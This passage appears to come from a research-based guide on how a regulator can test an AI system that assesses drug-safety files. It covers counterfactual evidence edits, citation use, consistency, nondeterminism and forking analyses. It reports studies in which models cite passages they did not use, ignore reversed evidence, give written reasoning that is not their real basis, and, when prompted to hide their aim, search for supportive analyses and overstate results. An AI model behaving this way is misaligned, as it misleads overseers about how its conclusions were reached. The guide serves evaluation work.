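A more direct test is to change the fact. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, often a year, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value has used the passages, and one that repeats the original value has answered from memory. Across six small open models, 1.2 to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to at least 89% of those answers, about as often as when they had used the passages.

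The result depends on how believable the change is. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. Edits should be plausible, because ignoring an absurd date is often sensible. They also have to replace the true value everywhere. An early version of the test left it in some passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. The largest Qwen model objected to the edited source in about a quarter of cases, and stronger models may notice such edits more often.

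Deleting the cited passage is a weaker test, because the model may find the same fact in another passage or remember it. Support checks don't solve the problem either. Abbas and colleagues found that an automatic support checker was no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, which is a good reason to expect support checks to fail on ordinary evidence. But their result also shows that the checker was weak, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered values and a careful reader would have noticed the mismatch.

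An evaluator can apply the same idea to a whole conclusion. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, had seven open models decide legal questions and name the authority, such as a treaty article or precedent, behind each decision. The models named the correct authority in at least two-thirds of their answers. But when the researchers replaced the authority and kept the facts the same, the verdict changed in 0% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the task. An unchanged verdict isn't always a mistake, since two laws can lead to the same outcome. In one task, the researchers changed only the name of a precedent, so keeping the same answer could be reasonable.

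The regulator therefore needs edits that reverse the correct answer. It could take 40 files in which a few reports clearly show that the medicine causes liver injury, and rewrite those reports so that the patients' liver tests were normal throughout. An assessor would confirm that the correct answer had changed from yes to no. If the system still answers yes on 10 of the 40 files, its answers on those files didn't depend enough on the reports. The regulator should also run the unedited files again, because some answers change between runs even without edits.

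### When unused citations matter

A citation can be useful even if the system didn't use the source. If an assessor opens a cited report and finds that it settles a claim, it makes no difference whether the system learned the fact from that report or from its training data. In decision A, the assessor reads the file anyway, so it is usually enough that the source exists and supports the claim.

How the system chose its citations matters more when someone treats them as the reason for the conclusion. Suppose the system concludes that a medicine is harmful based on the medicine's bad reputation, then picks six reports that agree. If a file of several hundred reports would contain six like these whether or not the medicine was harmful, they add almost no evidence of harm, even though an assessor who verifies all six may feel reassured. Verifying citations is separate from checking whether the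 cited facts support the conclusion.

A system that answers from memory instead of using the reports it cites may also get future cases wrong. It may keep answering yes after better reports have cleared a medicine, even if every citation in the test was supported.

As the regulator has defined decisions B and C, a yes from the system is enough to trigger the action, so the regulator should test whether the conclusion changes when the evidence does. If an assessor instead reads the whole file and reaches an independent conclusion before a suspension, the decision to suspend depends much less on whether the system used its sources.

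## Checking the conclusion against all the evidence

An answer can lack grounding even if its sources support every claim they are cited for. The system may have ignored contrary reports or given too much weight to weak ones, or the conclusion may not follow from the facts it cites. To find such errors, the regulator has to compare the conclusion with the whole file.

### From claims to a conclusion

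An assessor can do this in four steps:

1. Start with the list of claims from the citation check, and add any assumptions that the answer makes without stating them.
2. Mark the claims that the conclusion depends on. These are the ones that would change the answer, or push its confidence below the threshold, if they were false.
3. Check each marked claim against every report that bears on it.
4. Assume that all the marked claims are true, and look for a way in which the conclusion could still be false.

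Suppose the conclusion that the medicine causes liver injury depends on five claims: the patients took the medicine before they fell ill, blood tests confirmed liver injury, doctors ruled out viral hepatitis, the patients recovered after stopping the medicine, and the reports describe different people. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%.

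Claims in the same file are rarely independent. If these five were always all true or all false, the chance that all five hold would be 90%, and if no two could be false together, it would be 50%. Most real cases lie in between. For example, all five claims might depend on one clinic's records, which have a 95% chance of being genuine. Every claim is false if the records are false, but if they are genuine, each claim has a 94.7% chance of being true, which keeps its overall probability at 90%. The chance that all five hold is then 0.95 × 0.947<sup>5</sup>, or about 72%.

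Dependence helps here because the conclusion needs every claim, but it does harm when reports are supposed to confirm each other. Two independent reports that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong only 1% of the time. But if a doctor and a manufacturer have reported the same patient, their reports may be wrong together 10% of the time.

The medicine could cause liver injury even if one of the claims is false, so 59% is not the probability of that conclusion either. If the conclusion is 95% likely when all five claims hold and 30% likely otherwise, its probability is 0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.30, or 68%. The system would need other evidence to justify 95%.

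The fourth step catches conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, even when the evidence is accurate. Six patients may have developed liver injury while taking the medicine and recovered after stopping it. But if millions of people take it, a few would do so by coincidence, so the assessor needs to know how common such injuries are in people who don't take it. Likewise, sixty patients with healthy livers would not rule out an injury that affects one user in 10,000.

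### Evidence that the answer leaves out

Many automated checks pass a claim if any source supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that compares each claim with each document separately. If six reports support a claim and sixty contradict it, an ordinary check passes the claim, but this method also shows that 91% of the relevant documents contradict it. In the paper's experiment, three models received conflicting documents on 100 contested questions. For 51 to 54% of the claims in their answers, at least one document supported the claim and another contradicted it. Prompts that asked for balance changed those shares by less than two percentage points. The method counts documents without weighing them, so a vague report counts as much as a careful trial.

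A system that searches for its own evidence may never find the evidence against its conclusion. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave a public research agent the same documents on 36 contested claims, with either the supporting or the opposing ones first. By the fourth search, the agent's queries differed between the two orders 64% of the time. The researchers scored each document from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed from the whole collection's average by 0.57.

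The correction uses the recorded probability that the agent would pick each document, and it cut the error to 0.23. Predicting the direction of every document in the collection, without using the agent's search, gave an error of 0.24. A regulator that already holds the whole file can therefore use the simpler method of classifying every report as for, against or neutral.

Models have trouble weighing studies that disagree, even when given all the evidence. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. For 780 of them, the abstracts disagreed in a way that differences in study conditions couldn't explain, and reviewers had picked the better-supported conclusion. Eight models agreed with the reviewers on only 4 to 34% of these questions, even when the prompt pointed out the conflict and told them to choose.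 On every other kind of question, the four strongest models agreed with the reviewers more than 91% of the time.

In 69% of the failures, the model did not commit to a main conclusion. The regulator can defer an unresolved file, so these failures may be less serious than they sound. The researchers also ran several models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so the scores may understate what those models can do. When the models had to classify the conflicts, they wrongly attributed 35% of the real ones to differences in study conditions. This is more worrying, because an assessor who read such an answer would think the disagreement had been resolved.

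### Altering the file

Editing the file can also show whether the system's confidence moves by about the right amount. Suppose the file contains a study whose result is ten times as likely if the medicine causes liver injury as if it doesn't, and the system is 95% confident that it does, which is odds of 19 to 1. Removing the study should divide those odds by ten, to 1.9 to 1, or about 66% confidence.

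| Change to the file | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the reports | Yes, 95% |
| Remove the decisive study | Yes, 66% |
| Mark the study as retracted | Yes, 66% |
| Add an equally strong study with the opposite result | Yes, 66% |
| Reverse the study's result | No, 84% |

Reversing the result has the largest effect because it removes a factor of ten in favour and adds a factor of ten against. Nobody knows these factors exactly, so the regulator should check the direction and rough size of each change. The calculation assumes the study is independent of the other evidence. If a review in the same file relied on the retracted study, the system should discount the review too.

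AI agents often fail tests like these. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited the data behind 18 multiple-choice biology questions and used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm which answer the edited data supported. Three Claude models were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% with no data. Harmless edits left 98% of answers unchanged. When the researchers reversed the evidence, 61% of runs gave the newly supported answer and 30% kept the original one.

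Only 41% of runs gave the right answer at first and then responded both when the evidence was removed and when it was reversed. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but scored 31% on this measure, while the less accurate Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, so high accuracy can't replace this test.

The models' prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with codes raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. A scientist might also reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, and the multiple-choice format pushed the agents to pick an answer. The regulator should let its system answer "not enough evidence", and should run the altered files both with the medicine's name and with a code in its place.

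Confidence can change even less than the answer does. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) describes an agent whose accuracy varied by 63 percentage points across ten versions of a test, while its average confidence varied by only 12. It also warns that an unchanged answer is hard to interpret unless another edit has shown that the test can detect a change. The regulator should therefore include at least one edit so strong that any system that reads the file would respond to it.

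Some edits that should have little effect have a large one. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed identical financial data with or without one extra sentence about earlier research. OpenAI's Terra found a useful signal in 34% of cases when the sentence was sceptical, 68% without the sentence and 87% when it was optimistic. Real prior research should have some influence, but the optimistic sentence also produced more positive findings in data that contained no signal. The regulator could run a similar test by varying whether a cover note describes the medicine as "suspected" or "probably safe".

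Gathering more evidence could add a convincing but false report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that research agents sometimes adopted false conclusions from documents that looked credible, although models consistently recognised the same material as misleading when asked to check it. Checks before and after the research made this less common but didn't stop it.

### What automated checkers can find

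Grounding benchmarks test whether an answer stays within the documents supplied. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on one such benchmark, FACTS Grounding v2, with 74.2%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. These scores are from December 2025 and predate the current models. Grounding benchmarks also can't detect whether the supplied documents are one-sided, because they only check the answer against those documents. *ReportLogic* (2026) assesses whether a report explains how its evidence leads to its conclusions, but a clearly explained argument can still be a bad one.

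A claim can match its source and still conflict with the wider literature. Even experts find this hard to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check research reports in their own fields and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly on their own, and 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing AI checkers' arguments.

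The best AI checker agreed with the final answer key on 87.2% of the test claims, compared with 53 to 59% for tools that rely mainly on search extracts. The 87.2% may overstate the checker's accuracy, because it had helped revise the key. Reviewing the checker's arguments doesn't always catch its errors. In one analysis, when a specialist and the checker had both started with the wrong answer, the specialist never corrected it.

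Other researchers have tried to find the step at which an agent's work first goes wrong. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the harmful errors in 2,790 runs by research agents. Of the runs that ended with a correct answer, 36.9% contained at least one harmful error. Their checker lists the agent's claims, rates the support for each as direct, weak, missing or conflicting, and traces which later steps rely on the badly supported ones. The checker found far more of the errors than asking a model to read the log did, but it identified the first error in at most 24% of runs.

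The first error is hard to find because later steps repeat it. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which a search agent invented a claim and two other agents passed it on faithfully. In an example from *AgentHallu* (2026), a checker traced a false claim to the final answer, when it had entered two steps earlier. Sometimes an invented answer follows a run with no detectable mistakes, which *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) treats as a separate category.

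Automated checkers are good at finding claims that the supplied documents directly contradict or don't support. They can't detect a relevant report that nobody retrieved, and an expert still has to decide how much each study should count.

### What written reasoning shows

Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning helps an assessor find mistakes, but it may not be the real basis for the conclusion. Zhang and Li prove that no record of a single run can show whether it is. Two systems could write the same reasoning and give the same answer on the original file, yet respond differently when the evidence changes.

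In one run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and asked the agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing, then chose it anyway as "the only option left". A reader could see the problem in the agent's written reasoning. But in most runs where the agent kept the original answer after the evidence had been reversed, it never mentioned a conflict.

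AI judges that read a condensed record of each run did not help much. They preferred a run that followed the reversed evidence over one that didn't only about 12% of the time. This was largely because they were working from the original answer key, and the figure rose above 70% when they were asked to grade the use of evidence instead. Asking the agents directly how well the data supported their answers was more informative. They said the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal.

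The regulator should therefore ask its system whether the file supports the conclusion, and use the written reasoning as a list of claims to check. Before assuming the system said yes for the reasons it gave, the regulator needs to alter the evidence those reasons mention and see whether the answer changes.

### Rating the evidence as well as the probability

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Medicine and intelligence analysis both handle this with a second rating.

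GRADE, a system that many medical guideline panels use, rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs of unpublished results. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is large or grows with the dose.

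Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for analysts in US intelligence agencies. It gives fixed ranges for likelihood terms, such as 80–95% for "very likely" and 95–99% for "almost certain". Analysts must also explain their confidence in the basis for a judgement, which depends on the quality and quantity of their sources. They usually rate this confidence as low, moderate or high. They must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An AI system's "95% confidence" is a likelihood in this scheme.

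Suppose the regulator's file at first contains only individual safety reports, with no comparison group. The regulator then adds two large studies in which liver injury was three times as common among patients who took the medicine as among similar patients who didn't. The system answers yes with 95% confidence both before and after this addition.

| | Safety reports only | With the two studies |
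|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 95% | 95% |
| Confidence in the basis (ICD 203) | Low | Moderate |
| Certainty of the evidence (GRADE) | Very low | Moderate |

A calibrated system's probability already allows for weak evidence, so cutting the 95% because the evidence is weak would count the same weakness twice. The second rating is still useful because it indicates how much the answer might change with further research. A single good study could easily overturn a conclusion that rests on safety reports alone. The rating also helps the regulator judge whether its calibration test applies. If most of the test files contained comparative studies, the test provides little evidence about whether a 95% based on reports alone is calibrated.

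The combination in the first column should itself make an assessor suspicious, because experts who considered the evidence very weak would rarely be 95% sure of the answer. The system's confidence may come from what it learned about the medicine in training. In decision B, the regulator can still open an investigation, which would look for the missing comparison. In decision C, 95% confidence is below the 99% threshold with or without the two studies.

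## Running the same question again

An assessor who gives the regulator's system the same file twice may get two different conclusions, or the same conclusion with a different confidence. Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Answers often vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token and so should give the same answer every time.

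### Why answers change without random sampling

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each step rounds down. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) is 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010.

A common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this for ordinary use of language models. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result each time. The order of addition depends instead on how busy the server is:

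1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, so more traffic means larger batches.
2. To produce a token, the model has to add up long lists of numbers. In a small batch, the software may split each list among several processor cores and then combine their subtotals. In a large batch, it may give each list to a single core.
3. The two methods add the numbers in a different order, so they round differently.
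4. The rounding slightly changes the scores of the possible next tokens.
5. If two tokens are almost tied, the other one may now come first.
6. The model writes each token on the basis of all the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can change too.

The same set of requests would always produce the same answers, but a user can't see or control what other people send. A regulator that tests its system on a quiet weekend may therefore see less variation than on a busy weekday.

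In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers diverge. They gave a small Llama model 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them with the server handling several at once. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost nothing in common word for word.

Near-ties matter so much because a small change in a token's score changes its probability most when that probability is near 50%. If rounding raises one token's score by 0.1 relative to its rival, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but 99% becomes only 99.1%. In 50 repeated runs of four small models on four kinds of chip, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Reproducibility*) found that probabilities between 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% hardly moved. Larger batches increased the variation.

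Long answers contain more points where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny differences early in a reasoning model's work can change its line of reasoning and affect accuracy. Changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change the answer.

### Hidden dates and model updates

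Asking the same question again does not always give the model the same input. Many providers add the current date to the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with dates from throughout 2024 and kept everything else fixed. On multiple-choice questions that did not depend on the date, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates. On school mathematics, where the models wrote out their reasoning, it differed by up to 14 points.

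Comparing the best and worst of so many dates exaggerates the difference between two typical dates. For one Llama model, the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78% of its average accuracy. Even so, accuracy varied more with the date than with batch size (0.61%), numerical precision (0.52%) or type of GPU (0.48%), and as much as it did with the wording of the system prompt. No date was consistently better across models or sets of questions, so the regulator can't solve the problem by choosing a good date.

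The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 over one week in December 2025. OpenAI itself adds the date to this model's input. The model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions varied by up to 4 points during the week, but two runs on the same day always gave the same score, which suggests that the date caused the variation.

Providers can also replace a model without changing its name. The regulator should request a dated version if one is available, record it with every answer, and regularly rerun a fixed set of files. If the conclusions change more than they usually do between repeats, the model or its hidden instructions may have changed.

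### What deterministic inference costs

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the software add numbers in the same order in every batch, but this can be slow. In a test by Gond and colleagues, the matrix multiplication code that Thinking Machines published for this purpose ran 63% slower than the standard code. A server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

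Their own method generates the answer at full speed, then recalculates short stretches in fixed-size batches. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. The amount of extra computation depends on how many requests need deterministic answers.

Other methods may slow the system even less. *CoRun* (2026), which pads batches to control their size, reports 15 to 324% more output than the approach that fixes the order of addition. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic software increased response time by about 1.8%. A regulator with a few hundred files a month could probably accept even a system running at half speed.

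A "deterministic mode" doesn't guarantee identical results. *Vosti* (2026) reports that these modes in both vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, still produced different token scores when the researchers varied how the server processed a request. The regulator should therefore run its own repeats.

### Text, conclusion and confidence

Most decisions don't need repeated runs to produce identical text. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt in a set to GPT-4o mini 20 or 30 times at temperature 0. On average, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs. This counts every change of wording, so "the medicine causes liver injury" and "liver injury results from the medicine" would count as two answers.

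Two runs can also produce the same text with different confidence. If the regulator uses the probability of the "yes" token as the confidence, both runs could answer yes, one at 89.6% and the other at 90.4%. Only the second would lead to an investigation in decision B.

For a decision, repeated runs need to reach the same conclusion, with confidence on the same side of the threshold. For example, a yes at 99.2% and a yes at 98.6% lead to the same action in decisions A and B, but in decision C the regulator suspends sales after the first and sends the second to an assessor. The regulator should measure how often two runs give different conclusions, and separately how often they lead to different actions. Getting identical text from each run mainly helps engineers trace a fault. An auditor who wants to know why the regulator acted can usually rely on a saved copy of the answer.

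### Measuring disagreement

Suppose that, over a very large number of runs, the system would answer yes on a share *p* of them. Two independent runs disagree if the first is a yes and the second a no, or the other way round, so run-to-run disagreement is

*D* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

To estimate the chance that two runs disagree, the regulator can compare every pair from a few runs. If four of five runs answer yes and one answers no, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, so the estimate is 40%. The estimate for a single file is rough, but the average over many files is not biased up or down. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of pairwise comparison in *Consistency as a Testable Property*.

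Rabanser and colleagues use a *consistency score*, (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 − 2*D*. It is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the outcomes split evenly. When evaluators replace *p* with the share they observe in a small number of runs, the score is too high on average.

The reason is that the observed share, *p̂*, varies by chance, and squaring turns deviations in both directions into a positive amount. With *K* independent runs, the variance of *p̂* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

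average of (2*p̂* − 1)² = (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

For *p* = 0.8 and five runs, this is 0.36 + 0.64/5, or about 0.49.

| Share of runs with the same outcome, *p* | Disagreement, *D* | True score | Average score from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 32% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 0.96 | 0.97 |

If *S* is the average observed score over many files, the corrected value is (*K* × *S* − 1)/(*K* − 1). For five runs (*K* = 5) and an average of 0.488, that gives 1.44/4, or 0.36.

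Raw agreement can also look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the system answers no on 95% of files. Two runs that had nothing to do with each other would still agree 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the time. *Chance-corrected agreement* subtracts this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two runs agree on 93% of files, their agreement corrected for chance is only 0.025/0.095, or about 0.26, so the system is much less consistent about which files get a yes than you would expect from the 93%.

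### Disagreement sets a minimum error rate

When two runs disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. A disagreeing pair therefore contains one error in two conclusions, and a pair in which both runs are wrong contains two. Over many pairs,

error rate = *D*/2 + share of pairs in which both runs are wrong

So the average error rate is at least *D*/2. A system can meet an error limit of 10% only if disagreement is at most 20%, and a limit of 1% only if disagreement is at most 2%. The same minimum applies to questions with more than two possible answers, as long as only one is right.

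This makes repetition an easy first test, because it needs no answer key. If the regulator runs each of 149 files twice and finds no disagreement, it can be 95% confident that *D* is below 2%. To be equally confident that *D* is below 20%, it needs only 14 files with no disagreement. But the minimum includes wrong "no" answers as well as wrong "yes" answers, so a regulator that acts only on a "yes" still needs an answer key to learn how many of its suspensions would be wrong.

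Low disagreement does not show that conclusions are correct, because the formula's second term could be any size. Deterministic inference has the same limitation. If the system's answers on a file were split almost evenly before, deterministic inference will make it give the same answer every time, but that answer is no more likely to be right.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured consistency on two benchmarks as part of a wider study of fifteen models. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

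The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature 0 for models that allowed it. They also tried five rewordings of each task, made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but reliability improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores agents between 0.55 and 0.87 on how consistently they succeed or fail when repeating a task. Estimating consistency from five runs biases these scores upward, and correcting for this lowers them to about 0.44 and 0.84. At the corrected scores, one of two runs on the same task would succeed and the other fail about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent.

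These scores count only whether each run succeeded or failed, so two different wrong answers count as consistent. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

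Calibration improved in recent models, most clearly in Claude, but most agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination also remained weak there, since for most models, withholding the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than withholding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

An earlier audit by other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 for their main results. When they compared the full and cleaned versions, accuracy was higher and calibration noticeably better on the cleaned one, but consistency did not reliably improve. This makes sense because a faulty answer key distorts calibration but marks the same answer wrong in every run.

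The researchers argue that reliability needs separate measurement because agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often repeated runs give different answers. People can learn to avoid a fixed set of errors, but not errors that change from run to run. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. The researchers accept this for a model that is always right, but current models are far from that.

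The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would be of little use. The researchers reply that users can change the weight of each measure or leave it out. The regulator probably gains nothing from a conclusion that varies when the evidence is the same.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. The researchers also warn that agents may look more consistent at temperature 0 than they would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

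### Rewording the question

Rewording a question tends to change the answer more than repeating it exactly does. In Nicholson's experiment, rewording raised the number of distinct answers from 24% to 57% of runs, though some of those answers differed only in wording. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents handled tool failures well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely.

The score for rewording divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. This can miss instability. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same and the score is 1, although twenty answers have changed. Comparing the original and reworded answers task by task would count all twenty changes.

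Raj and colleagues compared pairs in this way for two agents, one based on GPT-5-mini and the other on Kimi K2. After paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, or added irrelevant text, the two runs in a pair typically had the same pass-or-fail result 75 to 90% of the time. Changes to the working environment were more disruptive. On a set of tasks that required the data format XML instead of the usual JSON, the Kimi agent's accuracy fell to 0.1% because it kept producing malformed XML.

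The regulator could write five versions of its question and have an assessor confirm that they mean the same thing. "Does the medicine cause liver injury?" and "Is liver injury a side effect of the medicine?" would probably qualify. "Have patients on the medicine had liver injuries?" would not, since some patients would have had them without taking it. If disagreement is 3% between exact repeats and 12% between versions, most of the instability comes from the wording. The 12% disagreement also means the average error rate across the versions is at least 6%, which exact repeats would not have shown.

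### What majority voting fixes and hides

The regulator can also run the system five times and use the most common answer. This works well when errors are random. If each run has an independent 80% chance of being right on every file, the majority is right 94% of the time, and two such votes disagree on 11% of files, compared with 32% for two single runs.

Taking the majority answer across runs makes the result worse on files where the system is usually wrong. If each run has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five independent runs is right only 32% of the time. If the system is always right on 80% of files and always wrong on the rest, accuracy stays at 80% however many runs are combined.

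Many errors seem to be of the fixed kind. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of financial questions. They varied the questions in ten ways, such as rewording them, translating them or reordering the options. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical answers to every variant. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all the variants, so a vote would have confirmed the mistake.

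Consistency still helped separate correct answers from wrong ones. Keeping only the answers that scored at least 0.8, about 90% of the total, would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared questions, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent, so adding a second model to the vote would help less than it would with independent errors. Some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, although the questions came from professional qualification exams.

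Voting can also hide how close the result was. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote can both produce a yes, but a 3–2 vote means at least two of the five runs were wrong. The regulator should record the split and could defer any file on which the runs disagree. If errors are random and each run is 80% accurate, it would then act on about a third of files and be wrong on only 0.1% of those. If errors are fixed, it would act on every file and be wrong on 20%. The five runs also share instructions and a method, so even a unanimous vote can't show whether a different sound analysis would reach the same conclusion.

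## Whether other sound analyses reach the same conclusion

Even if repeated runs always agree, an equally defensible method might reverse the answer. Suppose the regulator gives its system the medical records of patients who took the medicine and patients who didn't, and asks whether the medicine causes liver injury. The system has to decide whether to include people who already had liver disease, how soon after the first dose an injury must occur to count, and whom to use as a comparison. If experts could defend three options for each, these three choices alone would allow 27 different analyses.

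Human researchers face the same problem. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce), and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those of lighter-skinned players.

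### Five attitudes towards the same question

Studies like that take months or years to organise, but AI agents can produce thousands of analyses cheaply. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. The first was the football data. The second came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third came from US election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their stated ideology.

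The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each prompt set one of five attitudes:

- neutral
- sceptical, expecting the hypothesis to be false
- confident that the hypothesis is true
- searching for the strongest defensible analysis in favour of the hypothesis
- searching in the same way, with orders to maximise support by any means and keep the aim out of the report

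Each agent cleaned the data, chose its methods and stated whether the results supported the hypothesis. An AI auditor then read each run's full log and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

The runs that passed still disagreed, even about the direction of the effect on the election data. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher under the most aggressive prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 points on the programming trial. The sceptical and confident prompts produced only modestly different results, so most of the shift came from telling agents to search for support.

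### Why auditing did not remove the spread

The audit narrowed the differences. It rejected 21 to 23% of runs under the first three attitudes, but 53% and 57% under the two in which agents were asked to search. In the logs, agents often tried many analyses and overstated what they found.

But the auditor judged each run separately. If an agent chose a sound analysis because of its result, the auditor could object to how the agent chose it, but not to the analysis itself. If only 10% of the sound analyses of a dataset support a claim, an agent that tries 20 of them at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>).

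The auditor may also have made mistakes. It was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, and it rejected 18% of Sonnet 4.5's runs, compared with 26 to 48% of the other models' runs. Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, or the auditor may have missed errors that it would have made itself.

A reviewer who sees only the final report knows even less. Balaji and colleagues compared code with reports for 204 of the football runs and could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the code from the reports. For human teams, the figure was about 53%. They also identified 17 choices that arose in many analyses and varied between them. The choice most closely linked to the verdict was how to calculate the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate. Changing this can turn a significant result into a non-significant one without changing the estimated effect, so an auditor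 needs to see the code.

### Whether a stated belief is enough

Two studies seem to conflict on whether giving an AI agent a belief changes its results. In both, agents used the same series of international surveys to study how immigration affects public support for welfare. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) reported that an anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, July 2026) reported that agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions.

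| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Claude Code with Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
| Runs | 20 per agent and prompt | 20 per belief |
| Beliefs compared | Anti-immigration and none | Anti-immigration and pro-immigration |
| Reminders of the belief | None after the opening prompt | One before each round |
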